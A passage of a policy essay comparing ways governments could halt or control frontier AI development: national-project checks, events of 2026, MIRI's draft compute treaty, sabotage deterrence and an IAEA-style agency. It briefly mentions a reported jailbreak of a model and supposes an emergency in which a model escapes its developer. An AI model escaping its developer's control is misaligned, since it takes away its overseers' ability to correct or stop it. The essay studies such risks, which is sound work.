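Harris and Harris spent a year studying how the United States could run a superintelligence project and interviewed more than 100 specialists. One former laboratory researcher told them that the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs". They argue that China may sometimes know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government does, because Chinese spies can break into American companies while US agencies are not allowed to spy on those companies. A national project would give the government access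 to the work, but it would still need people who could understand it.

Harris and Harris want checks like those in the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group can use superintelligence alone. This is an odd model, because the US president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch. The system is much better at stopping a rogue officer from using the weapons than at restraining a reckless president.

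*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea, but gives a more useful list of checks. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or reject new training runs and any expansion of what AI systems may do. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Before each new stage, the project would have to make the case that continuing was safe.

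This would reverse the burden of proof in *AI 2027*, where worried researchers had to persuade a committee that Agent-4 was dangerous. The board would also have a stronger legal basis than a committee created by contract, and its members would be specialists instead of company executives who could lose power.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants warnings sent quickly. Staff would report every few months, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in its first year. Staff could also raise objections anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve them.

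These are good ideas, and several would suit private companies too. Their main weakness is that they depend on a government that wants the project to succeed. A president could nominate board members who favoured speed, and secrecy would keep journalists and outside evaluators from noticing. Although a single project is easier to halt than five companies, one person could also take control of it more easily.

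### What governments did in 2026

| | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* | Events of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How officials learn | Frightening demonstrations or discovered spying | Company briefings, then a leak | Amazon reported a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| Speed | Late, then sudden | Small steps for months, then a committee | Two models offline in about a day |
| Motive | Beating China and keeping AI secure | Beating China, then fear of the AI and the company | Foreign access to hacking abilities; limits on military use |
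| Instrument | Contracts and mergers | Defence contract, Defense Production Act | Export letter and supply chain laws |
| Company's response | "Voluntary" merger | Cooperation in return for influence | Anthropic sued the Pentagon and negotiated with Commerce |

Alexander credits *AI 2027* with predicting "something like the fight over Fable". That seems about half right. *AI 2027* predicted that officials would tighten their control over the most capable model for national security reasons, and some foreign employees in the story lose their jobs or get sidelined. But officials in the story never take a model away from the public before the committee votes. They also act through OpenBrain's contract, whereas in the dispute over Fable, the Commerce Department used export law against a company whose Pentagon business the government had already cut off.

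Both scenarios overestimated how much the companies would cooperate. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and went to court when officials punished it. Its lawsuits support the warning in *AI 2027* about using the Defense Production Act on unwilling companies. A president who tried to seize five companies' data centres in 2027 would probably face at least as many lawsuits, and a judge might block the seizures within weeks, as Judge Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures.

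The scenarios also focus on the White House. Other officials became involved in 2026, including Bonta and his counterparts in several other states, who sued OpenAI, and the European Commission, which gained the power to fine developers. None of them is known to have stopped a training run. OpenBrain's belief that only the executive branch could stop it may therefore prove right, even though many more people are now trying.

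It is too early to judge Aschenbrenner's main prediction. No government AGI project was publicly under way in early December 2026, but the period he named runs to the end of 2028. METR's best guess for Anthropic, a factor of about two, falls in the range that people in *AI 2027* find easy to dismiss, although the two figures measure different things. Trump's promise never to stifle AI's growth fits that part of the story fairly well. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, so ignorance of the argument is not the whole explanation.

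The scenarios include less about whether agencies could recognise an emergency. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* concludes that the federal government is not fully prepared for AI, partly because pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make recruits sell investments drive specialists away. Congress has at least ordered the Pentagon to assess where AI is going. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) summarises the law, which created a committee for this purpose that must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

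Unprepared officials may also choose a measure that fails to address the danger. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* warns that a public backlash could lead to crude policies such as broad bans on new data centres. Under a ban like the moratorium proposed in Texas, companies could keep automating their research in their existing data centres.

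## Proposals for an international halt or for deterrence between states

A halt imposed by one US state or one country would not stop developers elsewhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, developers elsewhere might need a couple of years. A long halt therefore requires getting several governments to cooperate or deterring them from continuing.

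### An off switch before a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development that could last for decades. Its researchers think superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all intellectual tasks, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with today's methods. Because most governments are not convinced, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask them to build an "off switch" as a less drastic first step. This would give governments the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere, without committing them to use it.

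A halt could go through three stages. Governments would first deal with any emergency, such as a model that had escaped its developer. They would then impose a pause of months or years while they set up a longer moratorium. The United States might begin the pause alone, partly to show other countries that it was serious. It would then have to negotiate much faster than it did with the Soviet Union over the START treaty on nuclear weapons, which took nine years of intermittent talks.

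Barnett and Scher want to know whether a president who decided to halt AI development tomorrow could legally do so. The events of 2026 suggest that the president could get a model off the market within a day, but would have no tested power to end a training run. The lack of a tested power is a good argument for preparing early. But building an off switch for AI development is not a neutral step, because governments would have to count chips and inspect data centres before they agreed on whether there was a danger.

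### What the draft treaty would ban

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Like the EU's AI Act, it measures training by the number of arithmetic operations:

- Below 10^22 operations, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must show its code and data in advance, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
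- Above 10^24, nobody may train a model.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.

The ban would start at a tenth of the training computation at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times as much computation as the treaty would allow.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many chips need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with an undeclared set could train a small model but would need years to train a forbidden one.

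The treaty's most controversial part is that it also restricts research. Researchers have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need only about 100 chips a little over six years from now, or just over three years from now if progress were twice as fast. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find 100,000 chips but would struggle to find 100. They would therefore ban work on better general-purpose training methods and better AI chips, while allowing specialised projects such as medical diagnosis.

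Each part of the plan asks a lot of a state.

| Part | What a state must be able to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Search sales records, power use and satellite images; follow new chips from the factory | Small groups of chips are hard to find |
| Monitoring data centres | Admit foreign inspectors, tell training from ordinary use, switch off chips that nobody can check | Secure remote monitoring may take two to five years to develop |
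| Limiting training | Review a run before it starts and stop it partway | Computation is only a rough guide to danger |
| Limiting research | Keep track of thousands of specialists, interview them, protect whistleblowers | A few people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach |
| Enforcement | Block chip exports, impose sanctions and, as a last resort, disable a data centre by force | The violator may have nuclear weapons |

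Large data centres are the easiest part of AI development to detect. Each chip uses about as much power as an average American home, so a big site needs conspicuous transmission lines and gives off a lot of heat. A government could hide the site in a mountain and generate electricity there, but *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published by If Anyone Builds It, calculates that powering 200,000 chips this way would take about 20 tanker trucks of diesel a day.

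Inspectors inside a data centre could limit the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than answering users' questions does, so limiting their speed would let a company keep serving customers but not train a large model. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the company's declared work to check that the company had described it accurately.

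The draft is already partly out of date. Scher and colleagues assumed that the models of August 2025 could do little to advance AI research just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. METR found that Anthropic's models now speed up the company's research considerably. Those models would still exist if training stopped today, so inspectors would have to check what people were asking them to do. Scher and colleagues warned that such checks would be more invasive and might become impossible.

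### The American and Chinese vetoes

An executive council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Both would have to agree to any new decision, and either could overrule the treaty's technical staff. In an emergency the head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

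Unlike most powers over AI developers, the treaty would make a halt the default, because training above the limit would stay illegal until both governments agreed to allow it. But either government could refuse to lower the limit as algorithms improved, and the treaty would then gradually weaken.

Surprise inspections are a bigger problem. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the whole council had approved the visit, so China or the United States could veto inspections of its own military sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries rely on their own spies and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

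If a member had credible evidence that someone was breaking the rules, it could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. The council would review the action, possibly only afterwards. These powers might work against a small country, but between the two superpowers they amount to a mutual threat of sabotage, set out in a written agreement.

A country leaving the proposed treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or destroy its large chip clusters. A government determined to build superintelligence would probably keep its clusters. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

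The US Senate could also block American participation in a formal treaty. Approval requires a two-thirds vote, so 34 senators could keep the country out.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will restrain each other even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one country came close to superintelligence, its rivals would expect either to fall under its control or to suffer when it lost control of the AI. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that foresaw this would not start. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

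Sabotage could begin with spying and escalate to secretly spoiling a training run, then to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power, and finally to bombing it. The threat of sabotage deters only if rivals can see the project, sabotage works, the threats are believable, and the conflict stays limited. Critics have disputed all four premises, and Hendrycks and Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

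David Abecassis of MIRI doubts that rivals would see the danger in time, because fully automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, and that most laboratories have lax security. Spies could probably steal a company's messages, but would then have to interpret them. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could not determine precisely how much the company's research had accelerated.

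The argument that sabotage would work is stronger. Data centres are huge, and nobody can currently defend one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long, and rivals could attack during construction.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, object that an attack might delay a project without deterring the state behind it. A state that gives in loses its programme, just as it would if a rival destroyed it, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still make the state spend money on protection and could steer it towards less dangerous methods. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow AI, but in making it they give up much of the claim that the threat would stop states from starting. An attacker would also have to hit several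 American companies, each with several sites, or a competitor could take the lead.

Threats are hard to believe when nobody knows what would trigger them. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. But a country could expand its AI research a little at a time and never give its rivals an obvious moment to act.

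Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line, and add that vague threats can also work. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack. Unlike a blackout, the change from mostly to fully automated research could happen inside a company without any visible event, and people in the industry already disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement.

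The last premise, that the conflict stays limited, is the most worrying one to get wrong. A government might attack because of bad intelligence. Data centres also serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, so the victim might retaliate harder than the attacker expected. Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even without their proposal. They want governments to agree in advance on the steps of escalation, to prefer cyberattacks to missiles, and to build data centres far from cities.

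Proponents of deterrence through sabotage are right that rivals may consider sabotage whatever anyone recommends. But their plan discourages some precautions that would otherwise make sense. Barnett and Scher note that laboratories would need enough security to keep out terrorists but not enough to keep out a rival state. That state could use the same weaknesses to steal the model and join the race.

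In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimated the probability of each step in the argument for deterrence, assuming that the United States leads and China considers sabotage. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thought it 60% likely that China would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, 60% likely that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These figures are one researcher's judgement, but they give some reason to doubt the claim that deterrence is already the default.

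### An agency like the one for nuclear energy

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) notes that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had expressed support for a similar body for AI.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a system in which national regulators would require companies to report large training runs and assess their risks. Companies might eventually need approval for each run. An international agency would check that each country's regulator was doing its job and would help to share AI's benefits. Countries without a certified regulator could not import advanced chips.

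This proposal is much milder than MIRI's treaty because governments could keep approving larger models. It would also leave most of the power to stop a developer with national regulators. The IAEA can't close a reactor or punish a country, but it can report violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto.

Anthony Aguirre offers a stricter version in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. He would cap the total computation behind any AI model's output at 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit for training, and limit how fast a model could run. Chips could contain a meter that stopped them after a set amount of work unless a regulator renewed their licence. The regulator would then have a true default veto, because it could halt a model by not renewing the licence.

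The comparison with uranium partly supports these plans. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce, expensive and easy to count. Their supply is even more concentrated. Belfield found six to 59 manufacturers for each item of sensitive nuclear equipment, but only one to three for many steps in making AI chips. Unlike uranium, chips can also carry security features.

But the computing needed to reach a given AI capability falls by two-thirds every year, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. Computing also has many more uses than uranium. Inspectors at a data centre have to find out something about the computing itself, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power station can ignore what people do with the electricity. A thief can also copy stolen model weights as often as they like, which is impossible with a stolen bomb.

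The proposals differ greatly in the powers they give China. *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly delay AI development, relies more on shutting down AI chips than on inspectors. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that the scenario's plan, called Plan A, would eventually put software on AI chips that lets either government stop them at any time.

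| Plan | Who could stop a training run | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | American or Chinese inspectors, for medium-sized runs | Could refuse a run in California, and block an inspection in China |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Any state able to damage the project | Could act alone, on its own evidence |
| Nuclear-style agency | Mainly national regulators | Would regulate its own companies, but could lose imported chips |
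| Plan A | The United States or China, through the chips | Could switch off American data centres, and face the same risk |

Congress seems very unlikely to accept the last arrangement soon. But when neither side trusts the other's regulators, giving each the same power over the other may be the only way to make a halt last.

### What Beijing can already order

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. Officials can order a company to suspend a service if a violation is serious or the company refuses to correct it. The rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so on paper they have much the same gap as the EU's AI Act.

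In practice, Chinese officials can do much more than those rules suggest. In November 2020 they stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021 they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi, four days after it listed in New York. In September 2025 they reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips. No American agency has limited the growth of American developers' compute in this way.

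None of these orders concerned a training run, but they suggest that Beijing could stop one quickly, since officials face few independent courts or legislators (what Tsebelis calls "veto players") who might delay them. Having fewer veto players also makes it easier for the government to restart the work or move it to a secret site, so American negotiators would need their own evidence that a Chinese halt was continuing.

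The Chinese government may also see no reason to order a halt. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's type of AI will lead to superintelligence.

### Whether enforcement would need an intrusive world authority

Critics fear that any organization able to stop AI everywhere would have to watch everyone who uses a computer, and that whoever ran it could abuse that power. *Keep the Future Human* replies that few companies make advanced chips, so a legal limit would need the cooperation of only a handful of them.

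Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compares Plan A's chip rules with American rules on medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers must register with the government and accept inspections. He reports an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers linked together, so officials could leave ordinary devices alone for now. If consumer devices became much more numerous, governments might have to tax them or require different chips. From 2030, Plan A would also ban new models with downloadable weights, and Alexander admits that this ban is a real loss of freedom.

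These replies work well for rules about factories and large data centres, but less well for MIRI's treaty, which would require police to look for groups of 17 chips and officials to question researchers about their work. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse such powers, but think racing to superintelligence is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of it. That comparison is convincing only to people who already think superintelligence is close. For everyone else, the research ban is a large sacrifice. American courts have also never settled whether the government may treat privately discovered nuclear information as secret from the moment someone creates it.

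### Diplomacy in 2026

More people inside the industry now want governments to coordinate, including Amodei and the employees who signed July's statement. Amodei wants democratic countries to agree among themselves first, whereas MIRI's draft would include China from the start. MIRI's approach seems more realistic for a halt, because Chinese leaders have little reason to accept limits that their rivals wrote without them.

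In January the Trump administration instead adopted rules for selling certain AI chips to China. According to Astral Codex Ten, the rules require chip makers to check who their customers are and how well they guard the chips, and to have an independent laboratory test the chips. Officials have therefore accepted some of the record-keeping that a treaty would need, but they did so to sell China more chips, and treaty inspectors would later have to find those chips.

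Even supporters of an international deal do not expect one soon. In *AI 2040*, Plan A stays outside mainstream politics until 2028 or 2029, when an intelligence explosion is too close for governments to ignore. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that governments should start tracking chips internationally before they agree on the danger, because every new undeclared data centre makes a later halt harder to verify.
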